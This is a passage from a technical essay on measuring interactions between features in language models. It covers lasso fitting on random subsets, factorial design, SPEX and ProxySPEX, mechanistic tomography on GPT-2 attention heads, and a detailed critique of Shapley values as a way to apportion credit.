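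Heredity can miss pairs of features that matter only together, depending on how the researcher measures the single effects. Suppose accuracy is 40% with neither feature, 40% with A or B alone, and 60% with both. Testing each feature alone in the unsteered model shows no effect, so a researcher who screens this way will discard both. If the researcher tests random combinations instead, B is on in half of the runs that test A, so each feature has a main effect of 10 points and heredity allows the pair. The two rows of weights in DNABERT-2 are a real example. Ablating either row alone did almost no damage, but ablating it raised the loss by about 1.0 when averaged over the other row being intact and ablated.

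Testing random combinations of features doesn't help if their effects cancel. If each feature raises accuracy by 20 points when the other is on and lowers it by 20 when the other is off, both main effects are zero. Even weak heredity, which requires only one of the two features to have a main effect, then rules out the pair. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but in a noisy experiment the small main effects left by near-cancellation are just as hard to detect.

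### Fitting effects to random subsets

The researcher first chooses candidate features, ideally including some with weak effects of their own. They then draw random subsets, steer or ablate the features in each subset, and record the outcome $Y$. Let $x_i$ be +1 if feature $i$ is on and −1 if it is off. The pairwise model predicts

$$\hat{Y} = c + \sum_i a_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij} x_i x_j.$$

In this coding, the main effect of feature $i$ is $2a_i$, and the interaction between features $i$ and $j$ is $4b_{ij}$. For the example with accuracies of 40, 50, 44 and 70, the coefficients are 9 for A, 6 for B and 4 for the pair.

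To find a sparse solution from $M$ runs, the researcher can minimise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(Y_m-\hat{Y}_m\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i |a_i| + \sum_{i<j}|b_{ij}|\Big).$$

The first part is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which sets a coefficient to exactly zero unless including it reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty. This method is called the lasso. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer terms, and researchers usually choose it by cross-validation. They repeatedly set some runs aside, fit the model to the rest with several values of $\lambda$, and keep the value that gives the best predictions for the runs they set aside.

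The coding can affect which terms the lasso keeps. If accuracy is 60% with both features on and 40% otherwise, a model that codes off as 0 and on as 1 needs only the pair term, while one that uses ±1 coding also needs both single terms. The two codings give identical predictions without a penalty, but the predictions may differ with one because a pattern can be sparse in one coding and less sparse in the other.

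The researcher then tests the fitted model on subsets that were not used to fit it. Testing on the original subsets would be misleading, since a model with 137 coefficients can fit 137 runs perfectly even if no features interact. If pair terms reduce the error on new subsets, the researcher keeps them and may try triples. If they don't, the researcher can stop, because the additive model is good enough for predicting combinations of this kind.

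### Sampling rate and intervention size

The estimated effects depend on how often each feature is on. If B is on in a fraction $p$ of runs, A's average effect in the 40/50/44/70 example is $10 + 16p$, which is 18 points at $p = 0.5$ and 22 at $p = 0.75$. Ma and colleagues repeated nine of their removal experiments, keeping each feature 75% of the time instead of 50%, which leaves the model closer to its normal state. Pair terms still improved the ranking of subsets in all nine.

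The sampling rate also determines how much data there is on each pair. With 1,000 features and a rate of 50%, the average run would steer 500 features at once, and the output would almost certainly be nonsense. A rate of 1% steers about ten at a time, but any given pair is then steered together in only one run in 10,000.

Intervention size matters for a different reason. If the aim is to estimate the effect of very small pushes, the researcher can divide the measured change by the size of the push, $\varepsilon$. Erramilli shows that the error in the result is at most

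$$\frac{L}{2}\kappa^2\varepsilon + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu,$$

where $L$ limits the curvature of the model's response, $\kappa$ measures how far a push of size 1 moves the activation, and $\tau$ and $\nu$ are two kinds of measurement error. Large pushes increase the error from curvature, while small ones magnify $\tau$. The limit is lowest at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2\tau/(L\kappa^2)}$.

But curvature also produces interactions between features in the same activation, so a push chosen to minimise curvature may hide the effects the researcher wants to find. It's better to test a claim about a given steering strength at that strength.

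### Probabilistic factorial design

When biologists change several genes at once in a large group of cells, they already choose a dosage for each treatment and give each cell a random combination. In *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) treat the dosage $d_i$ as the probability that a cell receives treatment $i$, and work out which dosages give the most accurate estimates.

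With no earlier data, a dosage of 1/2 for every treatment is close to optimal, whether the model includes only single effects or also those of pairs and larger groups. Each effect has a column of +1s and −1s, and the average product of two columns' entries is the product of $(2d_i - 1)$ over the treatments that belong to one effect but not the other. With dosages of 1/2 this is zero, so the columns are orthogonal on average. With dosages of 3/4, the columns for A and AB have an average product of 0.5, which makes the two effects harder to separate.

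Random combinations are slightly less efficient than planned ones. In a simulation with eight treatments, no interactions and 64 runs, the average squared error was 0.16 for random combinations and 0.14 for a resolution-V fractional design. Shyamal and colleagues point out that biologists often can't assemble exact combinations, but this is easy in a language model. There, the main advantages of random sampling are that the researcher can use any number of runs and doesn't have to plan which effects to alias.

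If the average number of treatments per cell can't exceed some limit, equal dosages are close to optimal. They proved this for additive effects, and their simulations suggest that it also holds when pairs of treatments interact. A researcher who can steer only about four of 16 features before the answers become incoherent should therefore turn each one on in a quarter of the runs. Adjusting the dosages between rounds to correct imbalances in the earlier data helped noticeably only when each round was small.

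### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Searching for interactions among hundreds of inputs is feasible when the interactions are sparse, meaning that only a few of them affect the output much. Methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" individually for the positive sentiment of "Her acting never fails to impress", although the two words are positive only as a pair. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) finds such combinations by masking parts of a prompt and recording how the model's output changes.

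SPEX deliberately uses aliasing, choosing its masks so that each calculation returns the sum of a group of interaction coefficients. If only one interaction in the group is large, the sum is close to that interaction's coefficient. To identify the interaction, SPEX repeats the measurement with different sets of words switched between masked and unmasked. The sum changes sign when a switch affects an odd number of the interaction's words, so the pattern of signs shows which words belong to it. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels, to tolerate some wrong signs.

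SPEX works with up to about 1,000 inputs. With 100 inputs, it needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of them, although there are about 79 million combinations of five or fewer. In tests on 10,000 unseen masks per example, it predicted the model's output up to about 20% better than methods that ignore interactions. It can fail if many interactions are large, because several will then fall into the same group.

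ProxySPEX reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth of the runs by relying on heredity. It masks inputs at random and fits boosted decision trees, which are many small trees whose predictions are added together. Each tree checks whether one input is present, then another, so it finds an interaction most easily when one of the inputs also has an effect of its own. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into effects of single inputs and interactions, and keeps the largest. About 200 of these were enough in two of the tasks. The trees did poorly in a simulation where groups of five inputs had a joint effect but no smaller combination within them did.

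Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX inside a model. They took 96 attention heads from three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, set random subsets of them to zero, and measured accuracy on 120 history questions. They used the effects fitted to 5,000 subsets to choose which heads to keep, then tested the reduced model on the remaining 111 questions. Keeping the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than keeping those chosen with an additive lasso, at every size tested and in early, middle and late layers.

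The 5,000 runs took about two and a half hours on one GPU, so a similar search over 100 SAE features is practical if the answers are short. The higher accuracy is good evidence that modelling interactions helps in choosing a set of heads. It is weaker evidence about any particular interaction, since a model can predict well overall even if some of its terms are wrong.

### Mechanistic tomography

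Medical tomography reconstructs the inside of a body from measurements that each pass through many parts of it. Erramilli treats interventions on a model similarly. Each one changes several components and gives one equation about their effects, and together the equations are

$$y = Ax + w.$$

The rows of $A$ record which components each intervention changed and by how much, $x$ contains the unknown effects, $y$ contains the measured changes, and $w$ is the part of $y$ left unexplained. The researcher starts with the simplest set of effects, tests it on new interventions, and adds interactions only if they are needed to explain the remaining error.

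Erramilli first tried this on a small transformer with 32 places to intervene, four of which accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect. Twelve joint interventions were enough to predict new ones with an $R^2$ of 0.935, whereas testing each place separately takes 32. Effects estimated from gradients were too large for strong interventions and predicted them with an $R^2$ of only 0.818, but multiplying them all by one fitted constant raised this to 0.960. Some failures of additivity are therefore a general shrinkage of the effects, which can be modelled without pair terms, as with the constants of about 0.8 that Yavuz fitted to groups of neurons.

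A shared constant can't represent an effect that appears only when two components change together. Erramilli tested for such effects in an artificial system of 64 components, in which two single components and two pairs had real effects. Additive models had an $R^2$ below 0.5 even after 256 measurements. A model with all 2,080 single and pair terms found the right pairs and predicted new interventions well after 64 to 72 measurements, depending on how strong the pair effects were. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements. With more noise, the method could still identify the pairs even when its estimates of their effect sizes were too poor for accurate prediction.

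Whether an interaction exists can also depend on which features the researcher chooses. Erramilli examined a transformer compiled from a program that detects the letter A followed by B. An additive model predicts the result perfectly if the candidate features include the finished "AB" detector. If they include only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", the additive model explains about half of the variation, and adding pair terms makes the predictions perfect again. A researcher whose dictionary contains the combined feature could therefore credit the behaviour to that one feature, while a researcher whose dictionary lacks it would report an interaction in the same computation.

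### One circuit that needs interactions

Erramilli then studied three groups of heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit: the name movers, backup name movers and negative name movers. One experiment ablated whole groups. Another ablated 239 subsets of the 13 heads and tested how well various models predicted the effect of ablating subsets left out of the fitting. The outcome was again the logit difference.

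| Pair term added | Interaction when both groups are fully ablated | Average prediction error | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.386 | 0.752 |
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 0.377 | 0.774 |
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 0.259 | 0.887 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.386 | 0.754 |
| All three | – | 0.236 | 0.907 |

The largest interaction is between the name movers and the negative name movers. Ablating the negative name movers alone raised the logit difference by 2.27, and ablating the name movers alone lowered it by 0.30. If the effects were additive, ablating both would raise it by 1.97, but the measured rise was only 0.14. The negative name movers have much less to suppress once the name movers are gone, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' account of standing opposition.

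The same pair comes first in both experiments, but the two measures differ for the interaction between name movers and backups. Under full ablation, this interaction is 59% as large as the largest one, but adding it to the model reduces prediction error by only about 7% as much as adding the largest one does. Full ablation measures one extreme combination, while prediction error depends on the combinations that occur in the test. The backups matter most when all the name movers are missing, which is true of only some subsets.

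As a more extreme example, suppose one interaction changes the outcome by 2 logits, but only when 11 particular heads are all missing, and another changes it by 0.5 logits whenever two particular heads are missing. If each head is missing half the time, the first interaction occurs in one subset in 2,048 and the second in one in four. With the rest of the model held fixed, leaving out the smaller interaction adds 32 times as much to the average squared error as leaving out the larger one. But the larger one still matters to someone who wants to know whether a behaviour has a backup.

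These results depend on earlier research that identified the three groups. Erramilli compared three pair terms rather than searching all the pairs of heads, and the prediction test used only one prompt template. The pair terms also left a three-way interaction of 0.32 unexplained when all three groups were ablated.

### A refusal response that doesn't

Erramilli found no detectable benefit from adding pair terms on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The interventions pushed the model along directions in eight layers, each computed from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Erramilli measured the outcome by comparing the log probabilities of several refusal openings with those of several compliant ones. He fitted models with and without pair terms at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, then tested them at 0.75 on 128 new combinations and 224 new prompts.

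An additive model with corrections for strength reached an $R^2$ of 0.9829. Adding interaction terms for all 28 pairs of features raised this only to 0.9835 and increased the average absolute error by 0.29%, with a 95% interval from a 3.56% increase to a 5.65% decrease. Erramilli had decided in advance that a 5% decrease would matter in practice, so the experiment doesn't quite rule out a useful gain, but it gives no reason to prefer the larger model.

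The steering was probably weak. The outcome's standard deviation, calculated from the published error and $R^2$, was only about 0.036. If that is in natural-log units, a typical difference between interventions changed the odds of refusing by less than 4%. Effects should be closest to additive when changes are small, so the result is weak evidence about steering strong enough to turn refusals into compliant answers. It is also weak evidence about how unrelated features would combine, because the eight directions represent the same contrast at different layers. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with 16 CorrSteer features, pair terms considerably improved predictions of overall accuracy.

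### False discoveries and noisy outcomes

Testing many pairs for interactions produces false discoveries. If a researcher tests 120 pairs at the usual 5% level, six will appear significant on average even if none interact. With 499,500 pairs, about 25,000 will. One remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of reported effects that are false. *STAR* (2017) does this while respecting heredity. In data from a fractional factorial experiment, its method selected all the main effects and three pairs.

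Choosing the largest estimates also exaggerates them. If none of 120 pairs interact, the largest estimate will still typically be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. With 499,500 pairs, it will be nearly five. Researchers should therefore use one set of runs to choose the pairs and another to estimate the size of their interactions. In the tests on a small transformer, Erramilli used 72 interventions to fit each model and 24 to choose the number of terms, and reserved 32 for the final test.

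An interaction may be specific to the prompts used to estimate it, so a test on new subsets of features should also use new prompts. The most convincing way to confirm an interaction between a particular pair of features is to run a separate four-run experiment on new prompts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. One simple test for interactions is to shuffle the outcomes among the subsets and repeat the whole search, including the choice of features. Any interactions found in the shuffled data are due to chance.

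When the outcome is measured from sampled text, random variation between answers adds more noise. With 4,000 graded answers, as in the earlier factorial example, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for a main effect and 3.2 for an interaction. Limiting false positives across 120 pairs requires a threshold of about 3.5 standard errors, so an estimated interaction would have to exceed 11 points to count. Halving that 11-point threshold would take four times as many answers.

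Sampling noise can also look like unexplained structure. If each subset's accuracy comes from 100 answers, sampling alone gives it a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the true accuracies of different subsets have the same standard deviation, even a perfect model can explain only half of the measured variance. Researchers can estimate how much of the error is noise by running some subsets twice and comparing the results.

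Another option is to avoid sampling. Kang and colleagues mask parts of the prompt and score how probable the model's original answer remains, which gives the same number every time. But a model may give an equally good answer in different words, and this score would count that as a change.

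## Dividing a joint effect into shares, and the case against Shapley values

Even an exact estimate of an interaction doesn't show which feature deserves credit for it. In the example where accuracy is 40% with neither feature, 50% with A, 44% with B and 70% with both, 16 of the 30 points appear only when both features are on. We couldn't assign those points to A or to B by doing more runs. Geneticists had the same problem when they tried to work out how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment.

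### Lewontin's argument against shares

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, nobody can quantify their separate contributions to a single event, even in principle. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, it would be absurd to compare the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar.

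Geneticists usually avoid this problem by dividing up the variation within a population instead, into a share that goes with differences in genes and a share that goes with differences in environment. Lewontin objected that these shares depend on the population. Suppose a researcher collects runs of a model with B always on and A on half the time. A then accounts for all the variation in accuracy between settings and B accounts for none, although B adds 20 points whenever A is on. If A is always on and B varies, B accounts for all of it, even though the model is the same.

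Lewontin thought geneticists should study the norm of reaction, which is a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The four accuracies for two features are such a table. He cited measurements of how well fruit fly larvae survived at three temperatures. The curves for different genotypes crossed, so the best genotype at one temperature was not always the best at another.

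Lewontin allowed that additive effects can be separated, because each cause then makes the same difference in every background. But he warned against assuming additivity just because a study found little interaction. Most studies cover a narrow range of environments, and interactions over the full range may be much larger. The same is true of steering, where an interaction can go unnoticed when the pushes are weak. Northcott, a philosopher, later extended Lewontin's critique and argued that the analysis of variance is ill-suited to measuring the strength of causes.

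Another philosopher, Elliott Sober, took up the problem in a 1988 paper on apportioning causal responsibility. He distinguished how much each cause contributed to a particular outcome from how much difference each cause makes across a population. We can calculate each cause's contribution in Newtonian mechanics, because each force on an object produces its own component of acceleration. The analysis of variance can't give us these contributions, because its results depend on what the other members of the population are like.

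A language model resembles both of Sober's cases. Features add exactly inside an activation, as forces do, but their effects on the outcome may not add. When they don't, a researcher can still say how much of an activation comes from feature A, but can't say how much of a right answer is due to it.

### How the Shapley value divides the total

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earns by cooperating. To apply it to a model, we treat each feature as a player. Let $v(S)$ be the outcome with the features in the set $S$ on and the others off, minus the outcome with all of them off. If there are $n$ features, the share of feature $i$ is

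$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all the features. The square bracket contains the effect of switching on feature $i$ in one background. The fraction in front is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features there are only two orders:

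| Order of switching on | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 10 | 20 |
| B, then A | 26 | 4 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |

With two features, the Shapley value equals the main effect. With more, they usually differ, because a main effect weights every background equally, while the Shapley value gives equal total weight to each possible number of other features that are on. With ten features, the two extreme backgrounds (none of the others on, or all of them on) together have 20% of the weight in a Shapley value and only 0.4% in a main effect.

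The Shapley weighting makes the shares add up to the total effect. Suppose any one of three features is enough to raise accuracy from 40% to 60%. The main effects are 5 percentage points each and sum to 15, while the Shapley values are 6.67 each and sum to the full 20.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it's the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total effect.
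- **Symmetry:** two features that have the same effect in every background get equal shares.
- **Dummy:** a feature that has no effect in any background gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one outcome is the sum of two others, each feature's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

The Shapley value is the unique rule only if we accept all four axioms. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers a rule that satisfies the other three axioms but not additivity. It gives zero to every dummy feature and divides the total equally among the rest. Under it, A and B would get 15 points each, even though A has the larger effect in both backgrounds.

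Kumar and colleagues think additivity is hard to justify, because the sum of two games usually has no clear meaning. The sum does have a meaning when the outcome is accuracy on a test. Accuracy is the average of the results on the individual questions, so additivity ensures that a feature's share for the whole test is the average of its shares for the questions, which seems reasonable to want. Efficiency is harder to defend here. Shapley's players divide real winnings, so their payments have to add up to what the group earned. Features receive no winnings, so this reason for efficiency doesn't apply to them.

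### Different mechanisms with the same shares

Very different mechanisms can lead to identical Shapley values:

| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Either feature is enough | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Both features are necessary | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| The effects cancel | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 0 |

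In the first three rows, each feature gets 10 points. Ablating one feature would undo the whole improvement if both are necessary, half of it if their effects add, and none of it if either is enough. An engineer can't tell from the shares which of these will happen.

In the last row, each feature alone adds 10 points, but the two together add nothing. A and B each get the average of 10 and −10, which is zero. An inert feature would also get zero, but A always has an effect in this example, and ablating it when both are present would raise accuracy by 10 points.

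Shares can also be much larger than the total. In Erramilli's experiments on GPT-2 small, ablating the name movers changed the logit difference by −0.30, ablating the negative name movers changed it by +2.27, and ablating both changed it by only +0.14. The Shapley values of the two ablations are about −1.22 and +1.36. They sum to the total effect, but as percentages of it they are roughly −870% and +970%.

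In 2021 Kumar and several of the same co-authors proposed the Shapley residual, which measures what the shares leave out. The four runs can be drawn as the corners of a square. In the 40/50/44/70 example, A adds 10 along one edge, 26 along the opposite edge, and nothing along the two edges where only B changes. These numbers are inconsistent, because A's total from "neither" to "both" is 10 if we switch on A first and 26 if we switch on B first.

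The method replaces the four numbers with the closest consistent ones, measured by squared error. These are 14 and 22 on A's edges, and −4 and 4 on B's. Both routes now total 18 (14 + 4 and −4 + 22), which is A's Shapley value. Each number changed by 4, so the residual, treated as a vector with four entries, has length $\sqrt{4 \times 4^2} = 8$. With two features, this length is always half the size of the interaction. It is zero when the effects add, so a nonzero length shows that the shares are incomplete. But it is 10 in each of the other three rows of the table, so the researcher still has to look at the individual runs to find out which mechanism is responsible.

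### What happens when a dictionary splits a feature

The Shapley value also depends on how many features the researcher counts. Suppose either A or B is enough to add 20 points, so each gets 10. Now suppose another dictionary represents B as two equivalent copies, and any one of the three features is enough. Each now gets 6.67, so the two copies of B get 13.33 between them, and A's share falls by a third even though A has the same effects as before.

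Kumar and colleagues derive the general rule for inputs. When a variable has a duplicate, A comes before both copies in only a third of the orders, instead of coming before the single variable in half of them. A's share therefore changes from

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{effect without B}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{effect with B})$$

to

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(\text{effect without B}) + \tfrac{2}{3}(\text{effect with B}).$$

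In the 40/50/44/70 example, adding a copy of B raises A's share from 18 to 20.67, because A has a larger effect when B is on. With more copies of B, the share approaches A's effect with B on, which is 26 in this example and zero when either feature alone produces the full effect.

This matters for sparse autoencoders because a larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. If A had five equivalents, and any one of the six features were enough to produce the effect, A would get 3.33 points instead of 10. The five coffee features that Ronge and colleagues found may be equivalent in this way.

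However, not every split creates copies. A dictionary might divide B's direction into two parts that are both needed to produce B's effect. It might also divide B by topic, so that only one of the narrower features is active on any given prompt. The consequences for A are different in each case:

| How the dictionary represents B | A's share in the 40/50/44/70 example | A's share when either A or B is enough |
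|---|---|---|
| One feature | 18 | 10 |
| Two copies, either of which is enough | 20.67 | 6.67 |
| Two parts, both of which are needed | 15.33 | 13.33 |
| Two features that are never active together | 18 | 10 |

The last row assumes that the researcher ablates features and calculates the shares separately for each prompt. The inactive feature is then a dummy, and adding a dummy doesn't change the other features' shares.

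A researcher can avoid the problem by switching all the copies of B on and off together, as one player, but must first decide which features are copies. Similar labels are weak evidence of that. Kumar and colleagues use a fairness audit to show why the decision matters. If a model uses a sensitive variable and another variable that always matches it, the model's score will depend on whether the audit counts both variables or only one.

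### What the average means

Each effect averaged into a Shapley value has a clear meaning, such as how much A adds when B is off. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the average itself is what people want to know. In their example, a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. A beetle with both mutations needs the right temperature to grow long wings, but it could lose either mutation and still grow them.

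The Shapley values in this example are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. The temperature correctly gets the largest share. But three causes that added 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the growth independently would have the same shares. In that case, a beetle with both mutations at the wrong temperature would still get a third of the growth, whereas the beetle in the example gets none.

Shares are also a poor guide to what to change. Suppose a person's score is $2 - (x-1)^2$ and the average score is 0. A person with $x = 1$ scores 2, and because $x$ is the only input, it gets the whole 2 points. Raising $x$ would lower the score, which is already at its maximum, even though the share of $x$ is positive. Kumar and colleagues gave this warning about explanations of automated decisions, but it also applies to steering, where trait scores often rise and then fall as the steering strength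 increases.

People may also trust the scores more than they should. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what Shapley-based scores represent but still used them to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

### What it means for a feature to be off

Most published criticism of Shapley values is about input attribution, which divides a model's prediction among its inputs, such as a loan applicant's age and income. A model can't normally run with an input missing, so researchers have to decide what $v(S)$ means when some inputs are absent. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that researchers have done this in many ways, which produce very different shares. They conclude that the proof of uniqueness means little in practice, since it applies only after someone has chosen $v$.

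A common choice is the average prediction over cases that share the known inputs. This can give credit to an input that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that returns $y^2$ and ignores $x$. In their data, the case $x = 5$, $y = 5$ is very rare, and in every other case $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2. If $x$ is 5, then $y$ must also be 5. The prediction of 25 is about 22.5 above the average, and $x$ gets half of the difference. They found the same problem in a real model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of ten measurements, but this method also gave credit to the other seven.

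This criticism doesn't apply to a well-run experiment inside a model. The researcher runs the model with the feature ablated and measures the outcome, so they don't have to infer it from correlations. If a feature has no effect in any of the runs, its share is zero.

Experiments on a model's internals are closer to what Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, which replaces each absent input with a fixed baseline value. They prove that, for a given baseline, this is the only version that satisfies a suitable list of axioms. But the researcher still has to choose the baseline, which here means choosing between zero, mean and other kinds of ablation.

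In a gated MLP, the choice of baseline can change the shares. Suppose the gate is at 2, the signal is at 3, and the outcome is their product, 6. If "off" means setting each to a typical value of 1, the gate adds 1 or 3 depending on which is turned on first, and the signal adds 2 or 4. Averaging over the two orders gives the gate a share of 2 and the signal a share of 3. If "off" means zero, the product is zero until both are on, so each gets 3.

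Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of the result for zero. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, they all get equal shares, whatever their values. The result carries over to SAE features because zero is their normal "off" value. If one feature is at strength 10, another is at strength 1, and the outcome is their product, zero ablation gives them equal credit. This correctly describes both features as necessary, but it doesn't mean they are equally strong.

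Replacing inputs independently also creates combinations that never occur in real data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three inputs, the third of which is always the product of the other two. Changing one input alone produces an impossible case, and the model's response to it may have little to do with its behaviour on real ones. They also describe how other researchers exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that a Shapley method uses. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

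Artificial combinations are at least as serious a problem inside a language model, because exact Shapley values, like full factorial designs, require testing every combination of features, even unrealistic ones.

### When an irrelevant input gets the most credit

In a series of papers, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and others raise the more fundamental objection that Shapley values can give irrelevant inputs more credit than relevant ones. They call an input relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output. An irrelevant input is never needed to guarantee the output, and changing it is never needed to change the output.

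Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two inputs:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are 1, and that input 1 alone guarantees an output of 1, whatever input 2 is. Let $v(S)$ be the average output over all cases that match the known inputs $S$. The average is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with input 1 known, 1.25 with input 2 known, and 1 with both known. Input 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its share, the average of the two, is zero. Input 2 gets the entire increase from 0.75 to 1.

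Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how common such cases are by examining all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one for at least one combination of input values. Across all functions and combinations, this happened about 10% of the time. In 1.9% of the functions, an irrelevant input had the highest score of all. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that functions of this last kind exist for any number of inputs from four upwards, so the problem isn't limited to small functions. These results don't show how often it occurs in trained models, which are not random samples from the set of all possible functions.

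Running the model with features actually off doesn't remove the problem. If we treat the two inputs as features and 0 as "off", the outcome rises from −0.5 with neither feature to 1 with both. Feature 1 adds 1.5 if it comes first and −0.5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.5. Feature 2 adds 2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is 1. Feature 2 still gets more credit than feature 1, although ablating it when both are on wouldn't change the outcome.

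In this setting, though, I hesitate to call the result an error, because feature 2 does add 2 when feature 1 is off.

The share summarises all four on/off combinations of the two features, and it misleads only someone who takes it to describe the case where both are on. A backup attention head is a similar case, since anyone who wants to remove the behaviour completely needs to know about it.

Shapley values for inputs are also subject to approximation error. SHAP, the most widely used tool for this kind of explanation, estimates them because exact values usually take too much computation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared SHAP's results with exact values for models where both were available, and found that they almost never ranked the inputs in the same order. With a dozen internal features, a researcher can avoid this error by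 testing every combination, as Yavuz did with neurons.

### When shares do no better than guessing

Even exact shares may not help to predict what a model will do. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the total, and linear, which is similar to Shapley's additivity axiom. It proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any such method can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring the model's behaviour. This applies to tasks such as describing how a model responds to small changes and finding inputs that it shouldn't be using.

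Shares don't show what each feature does on its own. Suppose accuracy is 40% with neither feature, 36% with only A, 30% with only B and 70% with both. A lowers accuracy by 4 points alone and raises it by 40 when B is on, an average gain of 18. B lowers it by 10 alone and raises it by 34 when A is on, an average gain of 12. These are the same shares as in the 40/50/44/70 example, where each feature helps on its own, so someone who knew only the shares couldn't tell whether steering A alone would help.

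The example works the same way whether A and B are inputs or internal features, so the concern also applies to internal features. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know and then testing the model on that directly, which is an easy remedy in internal experiments. Finding out whether A helps in the unsteered model takes two runs. A researcher who has calculated Shapley values from every combination already has both runs and only needs to report them.

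### Changing the game

Defenders of the Shapley value reply that many of these faults come from the choice of value function $v$. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), two of whom wrote the earlier refutations, argue that the value function is the sole cause of the misleading scores they had found, and propose several replacements. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts one that resembles the games political scientists use to measure voting power. A set of inputs scores 1 if its values guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. In the two-input example, input 1 now gets all the credit and input 2 gets none. In general, an input gets zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

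This change can affect the rankings a lot. Létoffé and colleagues (2026) compared the new scores with SHAP's on 11 datasets, measuring how well the top-ranked inputs agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset about iris flowers to 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which is fair for the larger datasets but not for the smallest ones.

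To use the new value function on features that change accuracy, a researcher must choose a threshold for success. In the 40/50/44/70 example, if success means at least 50%, turning A on is enough whether B is on or off, so A gets all the credit. If success means at least 60%, both features are necessary and each gets half. The shares no longer reflect the sizes of the effects, and a small change in the threshold can move half the credit from one feature to the other.

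Correcting $v$ solves the problem of irrelevant inputs but not the splitting problem, because A's share still depends on how the dictionary divides up everything else. If either A or B alone is enough to produce the effect, each gets half of the credit. If B then splits into two copies, A's share falls to a third.

Another reply is that a Shapley value is a legitimate summary as long as the researcher specifies the game. For steering, this means stating which features are the players, what "on" and "off" mean for each one, what state the rest of the model is in, which prompts are used and what outcome is measured. Once these are stated, the values 18 and 12 are exact answers to a well-defined question. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defends a similar position. It treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as equally valid kinds of explanation, because Shapley values describe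 average importance around a case and minimal sufficient sets describe what the model used in that case alone.

Stating the game used to compute Shapley values lets others reproduce them, even if they don't answer a useful question. Kumar and colleagues accept Shapley values only in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. One such setting might be an experiment that actually switches features on in a random order, because a feature's Shapley value is then the average amount it adds.

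Kumar and colleagues describe a method by Frye and others that averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Suppose A is in an early layer and influences B in a later one. The only permitted order is A and then B, so A gets 10 points and B gets 20. If either feature alone is enough to produce the whole effect of 20 points, A gets all 20 and B gets nothing. The method gives up the symmetry axiom to use what the researcher knows about the model. It doesn't help with features in the same layer, which have no such order.

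### Reporting the interaction separately

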